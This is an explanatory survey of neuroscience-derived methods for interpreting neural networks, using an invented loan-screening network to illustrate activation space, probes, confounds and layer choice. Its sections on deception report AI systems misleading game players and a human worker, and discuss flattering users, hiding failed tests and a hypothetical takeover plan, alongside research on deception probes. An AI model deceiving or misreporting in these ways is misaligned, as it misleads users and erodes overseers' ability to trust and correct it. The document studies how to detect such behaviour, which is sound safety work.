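# Population-level analysis of neural networks: interpretability methods from neuroscience

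## What population-level analysis is and where it comes from

Population-level analysis studies the joint activity of many neurons in a brain, or of many units in an artificial neural network. Neuroscientists turned to it because they can seldom trace every connection in a brain region, and because individual cells in many regions respond in confusing ways. They record many cells while an animal performs a task, then look for order in the joint activity, for instance by checking which stimuli produce similar patterns. The same methods can be applied to artificial networks because the recordings have the same form. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, describe activity in both brains and artificial networks using a space in which each neuron or unit supplies one coordinate.

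### Units, layers and activation space

An artificial neural network takes an input, such as an image or an application form, as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which outputs a new list. Each position in a layer's list is a unit, and the number at that position is the unit's activation for that input. In the simplest kind of layer, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same while the activations change with each input. A unit corresponds to a recorded neuron, and its activation corresponds to the neuron's firing rate, the number of electrical pulses it emits per second.

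All the methods start from a table in which each row is an input, each column is a unit, and each cell holds that unit's activation for that input. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, add a third axis for time, which in a language model becomes the position in the text. An invented network that screens loan applications gives a table small enough to check by hand. The network has one layer of three units, and the four applicants differ in income and in the district where they live.

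| Applicant (invented) | Income | District | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | north | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| B | high | south | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| C | low | north | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| D | low | south | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The invented network computes a score by adding twice unit 1's activation, unit 2's activation and twice unit 3's activation, and it approves anyone who scores at least 18. It therefore approves A and B, who each score 22, but not C and D, who each score 13.

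Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the layer carries information about income. She can't tell by checking one unit at a time, because no cut-off on any single unit separates high incomes from low. Unit 1 has the same activation, 3, for B and C, whose incomes differ. Unit 2 is higher for C than for B, and unit 3 is higher for D than for A. The score separates high incomes from low perfectly because it uses all three units.

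So the analyst reads the table by rows instead. Each applicant's row of three numbers gives a point in a space with three axes, one per unit, called the layer's activation space. A layer of 4,000 units has a space with 4,000 axes, which nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same.

The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their rows, taken unit by unit. A and B differ by 2, 4 and −4, whose squares add up to 36, so they are 6 apart. A and C are 3 apart. In this invented layer, two people with the same income but different districts are farther apart than two people from the same district with different incomes.

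Subtraction also gives a direction. The activations change by (2, 1, 2) from low income to high in either district, and by (2, 4, −4) from south to north at either income. These changes are concept directions, lines in activation space along which a chosen property varies. The two directions are perpendicular because their unit-by-unit products, 4, 4 and −8, add up to zero. A change of district therefore does not move an applicant along the income line. Bayones and colleagues collect many cases from the brain in which the directions for different task variables are nearly perpendicular, and suggest that this reduces interference between signals.

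A point also has a direction from the origin, where every activation is zero. Cosine similarity compares two points by the angle between their directions. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular, so it ignores magnitude, which is a point's distance from the origin. Magnitude can also carry information, as in recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, a visual area, described in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology* (Ebitz and Hayden, 2021). The direction of the population's activity indicated which object was on the screen, and the magnitude predicted how well the animal would remember it later.

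Variance measures spread as the average squared distance of the points from their mean. In the invented layer it is 11.25, with 9 (80%) along the district direction and 2.25 (20%) along the income direction. Principal component analysis (PCA), the most common way to shrink a large table, finds the line along which the points spread most, then the line at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. Here it would return district first and income second. In an illustration with three recorded neurons, Ebitz and Hayden found that the first such line accounted for 73% of the variance and the first two for 93%, which is why a two-dimensional plot can often represent a much larger recording.

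However, a property that accounts for a large share of the variance may not influence the output. Moving an invented applicant from south to north changes the score by 2×2 + 4 − 2×4 = 0, so region has no effect on who gets the loan, even though it accounts for four fifths of the variance.

A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something. By that definition, the invented layer represents both income and district. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish four things that people tend to conflate: whether a pattern carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format makes it usable, and whether the system uses it. The signals that leave the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain must process them much further to do so, so the information is useful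 but not yet usable. In the invented network, district is easy to read from the activations, but the network doesn't use it. Whether a model uses the information in its activations therefore has to be tested separately.

### From single cells to populations

For much of the twentieth century, neurophysiologists studied one cell at a time. They lowered an electrode into the brain, presented a range of stimuli and plotted the cell's firing rate against the stimulus. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used this method to discover that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular places, and Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, credit such analyses with much of the standard picture of vision. Even then, some researchers thought in terms of groups of cells. Donald Hebb wrote about assemblies of cells in the 1940s, and in the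 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues combined the activity of cells in the motor cortex into a population vector. Each cell contributes an arrow that points in its preferred direction of movement, with a length that depends on its firing, and the sum of the arrows indicates the direction the arm will move.

Bayones and colleagues give two reasons for the wider shift. First, researchers can now record hundreds or thousands of cells at once. Second, many cells outside the early sensory areas turned out to have mixed selectivity, which means that their firing depends on several task variables in combination and may change its meaning within a single trial. The invented units show a mild version of this, since each responds to both income and district. Each unit's response is the sum of the two variables' effects, whereas many cells in the frontal cortex combine variables in ways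 that a sum cannot reproduce.

A memory experiment shows what analyzing neurons together adds. A monkey feels a vibration on its fingertip, waits about three seconds, feels another and reports which was faster. In 2010, Omri Barak and colleagues compared the state of the prefrontal population from moment to moment and found that it kept changing throughout the wait but still encoded the frequency of the first vibration. Searching only for cells that fire at a steady rate until the animal answers would have missed most of this.

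In 2014, Patrick Sadtler and colleagues tested whether low-dimensional patterns affect what the brain can do or are just a by-product of correlated cells. They let animals control a device with their recorded brain activity, then changed the rule that translated activity into movement. The animals adapted when the new rule required joint patterns within the usual range, but failed when it required patterns outside it. Barrett and colleagues take the result to mean that the low-dimensional structure is functional. Ebitz and Hayden are a little more cautious, suggesting that patterns outside the range may be rare and hard to learn but not impossible.

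*Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019) describes a trend toward treating populations of neurons, as the essential unit of computation in the brain. Bayones and colleagues make the weaker claim that single cells and populations are complementary levels of description, and that single-cell recordings remain indispensable.

### Cells and connections, or spaces and movements

In 2021 David Barack and John Krakauer named two styles of explanation that researchers had mostly used without discussing them. The Sherringtonian view explains behaviour by particular cells and the connections between them. It is named after Charles Sherrington, who traced reflexes through chains of nerve cells. The Hopfieldian view explains behaviour by the activity of a population of cells and the transformations of that activity. It is named after John Hopfield, whose model networks stored memories as stable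 patterns across all their units.

A monkey watches a cloud of dots and judges which way most of them drift. A Sherringtonian account of this decision traces the signal from motion-sensitive cells to other cells, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. A Hopfieldian account treats the population's activity as a point in a space with an axis for the choice. The evidence pushes the point along that axis, and the decision depends on where it ends up. In this account, individual cells matter only through what they contribute to the space.

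The two views overlap. A Sherringtonian can accept population patterns so long as the wiring explains them, and a Hopfieldian can accept that the wiring is why population activity changes as it does. They disagree about which of the two is the main explanation, and researchers still dispute when a population-level account is enough. Both authors took part in the CCN conference session *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023). *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) places population-level analysis on the Hopfieldian side. Most of the methods for artificial networks also belong there.

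An older scheme from David Marr, who studied vision in the 1970s, helps place them more exactly. Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information, and used a cash register as his example. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because it fits the rules of shopping. Buying nothing costs nothing, and the order of the goods doesn't change the bill. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine adds. One register may store prices as decimal digits, add from the right and carry, while another works in binary. The implementation level covers the gears or transistors that carry out the steps. An explanation at one level may not provide the others. For example, someone could know every gear without knowing that the machine adds.

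Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that Marr's scheme applies only trivially to a trained network until somebody interprets the network. One can always call its activations representations and its whole calculation an algorithm without learning anything. They divide Marr's middle level into two tasks, identifying what a network represents and identifying what operations it performs on those representations. Population-level methods mostly address the first, though studies of how activity changes over time and experiments that alter it partly address the second.

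Mechanistic interpretability is a finer-grained alternative that aims to explain behaviour by identifying a network's internal features and the circuits that connect them. Davies and Khakzar cite the usual comparison with reverse engineering a compiled program. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* explains the method with three kinds of object: features, such as curve or car detectors; weights, which link features; and circuits, which combine the two. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) describe the approach as bottom-up, because it starts with the smallest parts and builds toward the behaviour. Mechanistic claims can be very precise. According to the forum post *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict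 what an edit to its weights will do. The same post acknowledges that statements about circuits cover far less than the behaviour of the whole model.

### The methods and their origins

Few of the population-level methods began with artificial networks. Some came to brain research from general statistics, and one, centred kernel alignment, comes from machine learning but addresses a problem neuroscientists already had. Lesioning and steering alter the network's activity, while the other methods only describe it.

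| Method | Origin in brain research | Question it answers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Comparison of brain images across different kinds of scan | Which inputs produce similar activity? | A table of pairwise differences (RDM) and its agreement with another such table |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Machine-learning relative of the correlation methods that compare brain areas | Do two layers arrange the same inputs alike? | A score from 0 to 1 |
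| Decoder (probe) | Reading stimuli, choices and intended movements from recorded cells | Can a simple reader recover a property from the activations? | Accuracy on new inputs and, for a linear decoder, a concept direction |
| PCA and trajectories | Recordings from motor and prefrontal cortex | Along which lines does activity vary, and how does it move? | A few axes, each with its share of variance, and a path |
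| Manifold capacity | Theory of how the visual system separates objects | How many categories can a linear classifier tell apart? | Number of categories per dimension |
| Functional localizer | Brain scans that contrast, say, faces with other objects | Which units respond more to one kind of input? | A list of units |
| Lesion (ablation) | Study of brain damage and silenced cells | What changes when activity is missing? | Change in behaviour |
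| Steering | Electrical stimulation | What changes when someone adds or shifts activity? | Change in behaviour |

### What differs in an artificial network

A neuroscientist records from a sample of cells, determined partly by where the electrode lands, and those cells respond slightly differently each time the same stimulus is presented. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists obstacles that artificial networks remove. A researcher can record every unit for millions of inputs, without recording noise, and return to the same units the next day. She can also read every weight and silence any unit or set it to any value. Other laboratories can study identical copies of the network, which is impossible with a brain.

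When researchers present the same stimulus to an animal repeatedly, its neural responses vary and form a cloud of points, so part of any analysis is separating that variation from real differences. A trained network gives the same point each time it receives the same input, unless its designers built in randomness. Without that randomness, a cloud of points reflects only the variety of the inputs, so the researcher's choice of inputs matters more.

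Full access hasn't made the networks easy to explain. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) acknowledges that researchers who know every low-level detail of a network can still struggle to find a satisfying account of how it works. Not everyone has full access, either. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) mentions systems that outsiders can reach only through an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. The developer of such a system can run every analysis in the table above, but an outsider can run hardly any, so most people will have to rely on someone else's report of the findings.

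Besides accuracy, the legibility and contestability of such a report matter. Legibility is how well people who did not run an analysis can understand it and use it to make predictions. Contestability is how far affected or responsible people can challenge a decision or claim and have it changed. Suppose C, the invented low-income applicant from the northern district, suspects that she was refused the loan because of her address. An analysis is legible to her if she can use it to work out what the network would have done if she had the same income but a southern address. The decision is contestable if she can take that answer to someone with the power to reverse it. The lender could publish a chart that C understands completely and still give her no way to appeal.

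## Deciding whether a coarse description will answer the question

The lender can test C's suspicion without looking inside the invented loan network. It resubmits her application with a southern address, and the score stays at 13. Other questions require looking inside. To find out whether the layer still carries the applicant's district after the lender retrains the network, an auditor has to compare patterns of activity. An engineer has to read individual weights to find out which ones make the effect of the district cancel out. An analyst therefore has to choose a level of description before choosing a method.

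### Deception at three levels

In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, Zhonghao He and colleagues use the example of deception to show how the questions change from one of Marr's levels to the next. AI systems have given other players false information to win a game and misled a human worker to get a task done.

At the computational level, an analyst asks what purpose deception serves in the model's overall behaviour, what counts as success or failure, and what determines whether the model lies or tells the truth. The analyst also has to define lying for such a system, because the rest of the analysis depends on that definition. A model that repeats a mistake from its training data makes a false statement without deceiving anyone, so a decoder trained to separate true statements from false ones doesn't necessarily detect lies.

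At the level of representation and algorithm, an analyst asks which procedures could produce deception and which of them the model follows. This includes asking how the model represents the true state of the world and an intention to deceive, and how the two combine to determine its answer. Population-level methods are most useful at this level. For example, an analyst could give the model each of several facts with and without a reason to mislead, then check whether its activations vary along one direction with the facts and along another with the reason.

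At the implementation level, researchers look for the circuits that carry out the algorithm. They ask whether the relevant representations are in particular parts of the model or spread throughout it, and what individual layers, units and attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) contribute.

In 2024, He and colleagues thought that most research had concentrated on implementation and had left the computational level, which they call perhaps primary, relatively underexplored. They ask researchers to state the level of their main claim. For example, "This model can complete sentences grammatically" is a claim about computation. "It finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and then chooses the verb" is a claim about an algorithm and needs different evidence. "These units encode whether the subject is singular or plural" is a claim about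 implementation and could be true even if the proposed algorithm were wrong.

### What a population-level method can and cannot answer

Most practical questions about a model are narrower than "does it deceive?", and researchers can usually tell in advance whether a coarse description will answer them.

| Question | Can a population-level method answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this information present in the layer? | Yes, if a decoder can recover it from new inputs. A failed decoder does not show that it is absent. |
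| Did fine-tuning (further training on new data) change this layer? | Yes, for the inputs tested, by comparing the layer before and after. |
| Do two models group cases alike? | Yes, for the cases tested. |
| Does the model use the information? | Only with a lesion or steering experiment. |
| What exact steps does the model carry out? | No. |
| Is there nothing else in the layer? | No. |

The invented layer shows why the answer to the last two questions is no. If the analyst swaps the columns for units 1 and 2, every distance between applicants stays the same, and A and B are still 6 apart, so the analyst can't tell from a table of distances which unit does what. The activations alone also don't show how the network arrived at them. The network might take income from a salary field or infer it from a job title, and if both methods give the same income for all four applicants, the activations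 could be identical.

The layer has three units and so three perpendicular directions. Income and district take up two, and the third, (2, −2, −1), might carry something else. Multiplying each applicant's activations by these numbers and adding the products gives −5 for all four applicants, so the direction looks empty. But it may carry a property in which these applicants don't differ, such as whether someone has defaulted on a loan before. A large model has thousands of directions per layer, and no stimulus set varies every property they could carry.

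### The case for working from the top down

In a complex system, huge numbers of parts interact through many weak connections, and important patterns appear only when the parts act together. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracing single molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, applies this reasoning to AI models and recommends starting with patterns of activity across many units. It notes that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, and takes this as a sign that the organization of the parts matters more than the parts themselves. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if several layers do similar work, removing one will change little, and a detailed account of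 the circuits could describe that redundancy too.

The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can keep in mind may take less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph captured everything the model did, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A readable explanation therefore has to leave a great deal out. It tends to omit the unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the inputs on which a system does harm.

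The commentary also reviews the results of mechanistic work. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, but a 2020 study found that they barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. In 2021, researchers found a unit in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months identifying the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

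Sparse autoencoders were the most prominent attempt to fix this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept, even if the model's own units do not. In March 2025, Google DeepMind lowered the priority of this work after disappointing results, including a test in which sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. *Methodological disaster zone* cites the benchmark AxBench, where they also did worse than simple baselines.

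The commentary's author, who has worked on representation engineering, recommends it as the alternative. This method finds patterns for concepts such as honesty across many units and strengthens or suppresses them. The failures are still real, though most are failures of particular tools. They show that researchers repeatedly claimed too much for fine-grained explanations, but they don't rule out such explanations.

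### The case for fine detail

The compression argument also counts against coarse descriptions, since they leave out even more. Suppose a fifth applicant, E, has a high income and lives in the north but is self-employed, and her activations are 3, 5 and 2. She scores 15, so the network refuses her. The description "the network approves people with high incomes" fits the first four applicants but not E, and an analyst who had seen only those four would have had no warning. Someone who traced the weights from the application form to the units might have noticed, before E applied, that self-employment lowers the score.

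Researchers usually avoid studying single units because the units seem to make no sense. A unit is called polysemantic when it appears to have several unrelated functions. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network with more concepts than units represents unrelated concepts in the same units because those concepts rarely interfere with each other. If that is right, the concepts in each unit have to be separated before anyone can study them, which is the purpose of sparse autoencoders.

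In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that apparent polysemanticity, in which one unit responds to unrelated things, was mostly a misreading. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped publish the evidence he now rejects. The best-known polysemantic unit, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shapes. He explains many other apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit comes to respond to additional, related patterns during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

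He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the units in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the improved version.

His main figures for language models come from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He treats a unit's positive and negative activations as separate poles, and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the audit preliminary and the whole essay a working hypothesis. He notes that the share of units with one job depends on how many weak activations the analyst includes and on what she counts as "one thing".

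Many readers compare the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from 2023, when Cammarata's project at OpenAI tried to explain units automatically. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the two numbers are not directly comparable. The 2023 figure came from an older model, GPT-2 XL, and a different test. The Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 units from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The margin of error for that sample is about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the increase. Better tools or a looser standard for what counts as one meaning could explain it.

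Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. The Hindustan Times reports a deeper objection, that even if researchers understand some of what a unit does, they will struggle to guarantee that they have the complete picture, because units act in combination. For example, a unit that recognizes pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks.

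The invented network has the same problem as the example, since an analyst who had a correct label for unit 1 still would not know whom the network approves.

### What other studies add

Since October, researchers have tested parts of Cammarata's claim more carefully. Most of this work concerns neurons, the units in a language model's MLP blocks, which process each position in a text separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports that these neurons are sparse, predictable and describable in a few words. Cammarata is a co-author.

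Their test of sparsity keeps the units with the strongest activations at each token (a word or piece of a word), sets the rest to zero, and measures how much the model's prediction error rises. They ran it on a model that divides its MLP units among many "experts" and sends each token to a few of them. When they kept 320 of the 4,096 units in the chosen experts (about 8%), prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

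inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the sparsity figures come from a single model. This pseudonymous reply allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many units 23 open models had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more units overall that it needed about twenty times as many per token. A person who wants to account for one prediction therefore has more units to read as models grow, even if each unit is easier to understand.

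Support for working with the model's own units also predates Cammarata's essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP units are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and used this to trace circuits directly through the units. If that holds up, the poor record of sparse autoencoders is weaker evidence against fine-grained work in general, because researchers can do it without them.

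A description can also use small groups of units, a level between single units and whole layers. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for finding groups that support a common computation, without specifying the behaviour in advance. In Llama-3.1-8B it found thousands of groups, for tasks such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. Groups of at most 128 units passed tests of necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. A short list of units may explain those prompts better than a direction through the whole layer, but the method found no passing group of that size for the rest.

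None of this fully answers the compression argument. Labelling every unit in a large model would produce a list of a million or more entries, which nobody could read and which would not by itself be enough to predict what the model does. Cammarata replies that each explained unit limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, so explaining some units makes the others easier to explain. He adds that AI agents can run the experiments at a scale that people can't. He thinks mapping the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about.

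Cammarata's example, which thezvi quotes, is deception. He calls the word a useful starting point, but expects the building blocks of deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure that matters for safety and that nobody will find without looking. This is plausible, because bluffing in a game, flattering a user and hiding a failed test could involve different mechanisms. One "deception" direction might track what they share but miss a fourth kind. But someone who only wants to know whether fine-tuning made a model's responses to honest and dishonest instructions more alike doesn't need that structure, and waiting for a complete description of it would leave the question unanswered for years.

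testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one of the original aims of mechanistic interpretability was to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. That is a high bar for both sides. A unit's label and a concept direction both come from a particular set of inputs, and either can fail on inputs of another kind, as the label for the BERT unit did.

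The roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes several routes to safer AI, including using neuroscience methods to advance interpretability, fine-tuning models on brain data, and building architectures inspired by cognition. Its advice is about what the field should pursue, and an analyst with one question about one model can use a simpler procedure.

### Choosing a level

1. Write the question as a claim that could turn out to be false, and say which inputs it covers. "This layer carries the district for applicants like these four" is specific enough to test, and "the network is fair" is not.
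2. If comparing outputs would settle the claim, compare outputs. C's question needs nothing more, and neither does any other question that an outsider can test by changing one entry on the form.
3. If the claim is about what information is present, how a model groups cases, or whether a layer has changed, use a population-level method. Add a lesion or steering experiment if the claim is that the model uses the information.
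4. If the claim is about the steps of a calculation, or has to predict what happens when someone edits a particular weight, trace units and weights. Choose a narrow behaviour, and check first that you have access to the weights.
5. If the claim contains "never" or "nothing else", replace it with one about a stated range of inputs. Neither coarse nor fine methods can currently establish the stronger version for a large model.
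6. Before starting, decide which errors would make you look more closely. If the coarse description predicts that the network will approve E and it refuses her, examine her case unit by unit before averaging it in with the others.

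## Choosing the inputs and recording the activations

Population-level methods work on a table of activations. The analyst determines the rows by choosing the inputs and the columns by choosing a layer. The study that found the misleading unit in BERT shows how much the choice of inputs matters.

### A unit whose meaning changed with the dataset

In 2021 a team at Google gave BERT 164,246 questions from Quora and looked for the ones that activated particular units most strongly. For unit 221 in the last layer, the top questions asked what a song meant, including one about Eric Clapton's "Angel", so the unit seemed to detect song titles. But when the team ran the same model on 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences for unit 221 began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In online novels, the top sentences described characters taking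 out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, checked whether unit 221 was unusual. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was the ten that most activated a unit or a random ten. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets and 14% of the random sets. But the patterns depended on the dataset, and units averaged 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

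The datasets were part of the cause. They occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so a unit's top sentences come from a different region in each dataset. BERT also puts similar sentences close together, so the most extreme points in any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common, even if the direction itself is meaningless. Some annotators were also much quicker than others to see a pattern.

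The problem affects directions as well as single units. The team repeated the test with random directions through the whole layer, and both annotators found patterns in 82% of those sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions that held up across datasets. They also checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rose. This was true of 23–30% of the pairs of units and words in any one dataset, and of 1.9% in all four. That 1.9% is far more than chance would give, but less than a tenth of the share in any single dataset.

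In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in the automatic labelling of sparse autoencoder features, where one language model describes each feature and another scores the description. They scored features from two language models on several collections of text. Average scores were fairly stable, but the list of best features was not. On three of the four scores they tried, the ten best features from one random sample had no reliable overlap with the ten best from another sample of the same collection. Because both samples came from the same collection, the difference can't be explained by features that respond only to one kind of text, such as computer code. Rewording the descriptions changed most rankings much less than choosing different examples did.

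Any finding therefore needs to be tested on a second dataset, or at least on varied text. For example, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports that the top prompts for its units came from at least two parts of a large mixed collection.

### Separating the factor of interest from its confounds

A second dataset can show that an interpretation is wrong without showing why. Often the cause is a confound, a property that varies along with the one the analyst is studying. For example, animals differ from tools in shape as well as category, so a layer that separates photographs of the two might be responding to either difference.

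The remedy is to cross the two factors, so that every value of one occurs with every value of the other. Stefania Bracci and Hans Op de Beeck did this with 54 images, one for each combination of six categories and nine shapes, so knowing an image's shape doesn't help anyone guess its category (*Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category*). With this design, *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* found that shape information fell from 18% to 10% between the earliest visual area and the front of the ventral temporal cortex in humans, while category information rose from below zero to 40%.

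Crossing can also reveal a difference between networks and the brain that doesn't show up with ordinary photographs. According to *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*, when researchers varied whether something was an animal independently of whether it looked like one, image networks mostly represented what it was, while the ventral temporal cortex mostly represented how it looked. In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) found that networks represented animal-shaped objects as the brain does only after being trained on such objects.

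The loan example can use the same design. Suppose the lender has replaced its first network with a new one, which also has three units. An auditor submits four invented applications, a to d, one for each combination of two income levels and two districts, now labelled A and B.

| Application (invented) | Income | District | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | high | A | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
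| b | high | B | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| c | low | A | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| d | low | B | −2 | −1 | 0.5 |

If she had recorded only a and d, she couldn't have told whether unit 1 follows income or district. With all four, she can see that it follows income.

Everything else about the inputs should match, including their length and, for a language model, their wording. Position in the text is an easy confound to miss. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) found that language models' activations matched brain recordings much better when the activations included information about word position. To test the rival explanation that a model responds only to individual words, an analyst can scramble their order, as *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) did, which keeps the words but destroys the sentence. The two sets of inputs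 that a functional localizer contrasts should be matched in the same way.

Confounds are especially troublesome in research on lying. A model that gives a true answer is usually also following its instructions and producing likely text, so a decoder trained on ordinary examples may learn to detect any of the three. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) separated them by adding examples in which the instructions conflict with the truth. Only the decoder trained on these examples scored above 0.9 in every condition, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), decoders trained only on neutrally worded examples failed after trivial changes of wording, but adding four writing styles to the training examples made them work on other styles too. Some of the decoders still detected prompts that told the model to deceive, whether or not it succeeded.

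The analyst should also set aside some inputs for a final test before looking at any results. If possible, these inputs should be absent from the model's training data. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, for example, kept its 118 test images out of the network's training.

A random split can give misleading test results when some examples are near-copies of others. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) describes brain scans taken every two seconds while people listened to language. Neighbouring scans resemble each other, so shuffling them puts near-copies of the test scans in the training set. After shuffling, a simple baseline predicted the scans about 104 times as well as the language model GPT2-XL did. Sentences from one article or template can be near-copies too, so all of them belong on the same side of the split.

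With only four applications, the invented auditor has none to set aside. A real study would need many applications for each combination of income and district, with different jobs and loan sizes. Having few inputs and many units can also inflate some similarity scores.

### Choosing the layer and the token

The same information can be easier to read from one layer than from another. In BERT, for example, decoders identify parts of speech best from the middle layers, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) confirms. An analyst who doesn't know which layer to use can record them all, but should choose one before opening the test inputs. Testing 24 layers and reporting only the best result makes it more likely that the result is due to luck.

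The researcher also has to say where in the layer she recorded. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. A recording of the block's output will differ from a recording of the total.

A language model produces a separate list of activations for every token. In most models that generate text, each token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so only the last token can reflect the whole input. But the last token's activations also depend heavily on what that token is, so all the inputs should end with the same words. In BERT, each token's activations depend on the text both before and after it, so Bolukbasi and colleagues could record the activations of a special marker at the start of each sentence.

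Averaging over all tokens avoids having to choose one, but it dilutes information that only a few tokens carry, and a single extreme token can distort the average. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a very small number of activations can be as much as 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two particular units, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

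Suppose a unit's activation is 2,000 at the first token and 1 everywhere else. Its average is about 101 over a text of 20 tokens and about 51 over a text of 40, so the average depends mostly on the length of the text. The analyst can prevent this by leaving the extreme tokens out of the average, but she has to find them first. In Mistral-7B, according to *House of Cards* (2024), the massive activations are at the first full stop, but they move to the start when the input begins with a beginning-of-text marker. Two laboratories could therefore record different averages from the same sentence if only one included the marker.

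### Centring and scaling

Centring subtracts each unit's average activation over all the inputs, leaving only the differences in activation between inputs. The invented recording needs no centring because each unit already averages zero. The average squared activations of the three units are 4, 1 and 0.25, so the total variance is 5.25.

Unit 1 changes only with income and accounts for 76% of the variance. Unit 2 changes only with district and accounts for 19%. Unit 3 accounts for the remaining 5% and changes only with the interaction between income and district, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Living in district A instead of B raises unit 3's activation by 1 for a high earner and lowers it by 1 for a low earner. As the first network showed, a large share of the variance doesn't imply a large effect on the decision, so we can't tell from the recording how the new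 network uses any of these activations.

Scaling divides each unit's activations by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Here the standard deviations are 2, 1 and 0.5, so every scaled activation is 1 or −1, and income, district and their interaction each account for a third of the variance. Both sets of shares are valid. The unscaled shares describe the activations the network passes on, while scaling gives every unit equal weight, including units that barely respond to anything.

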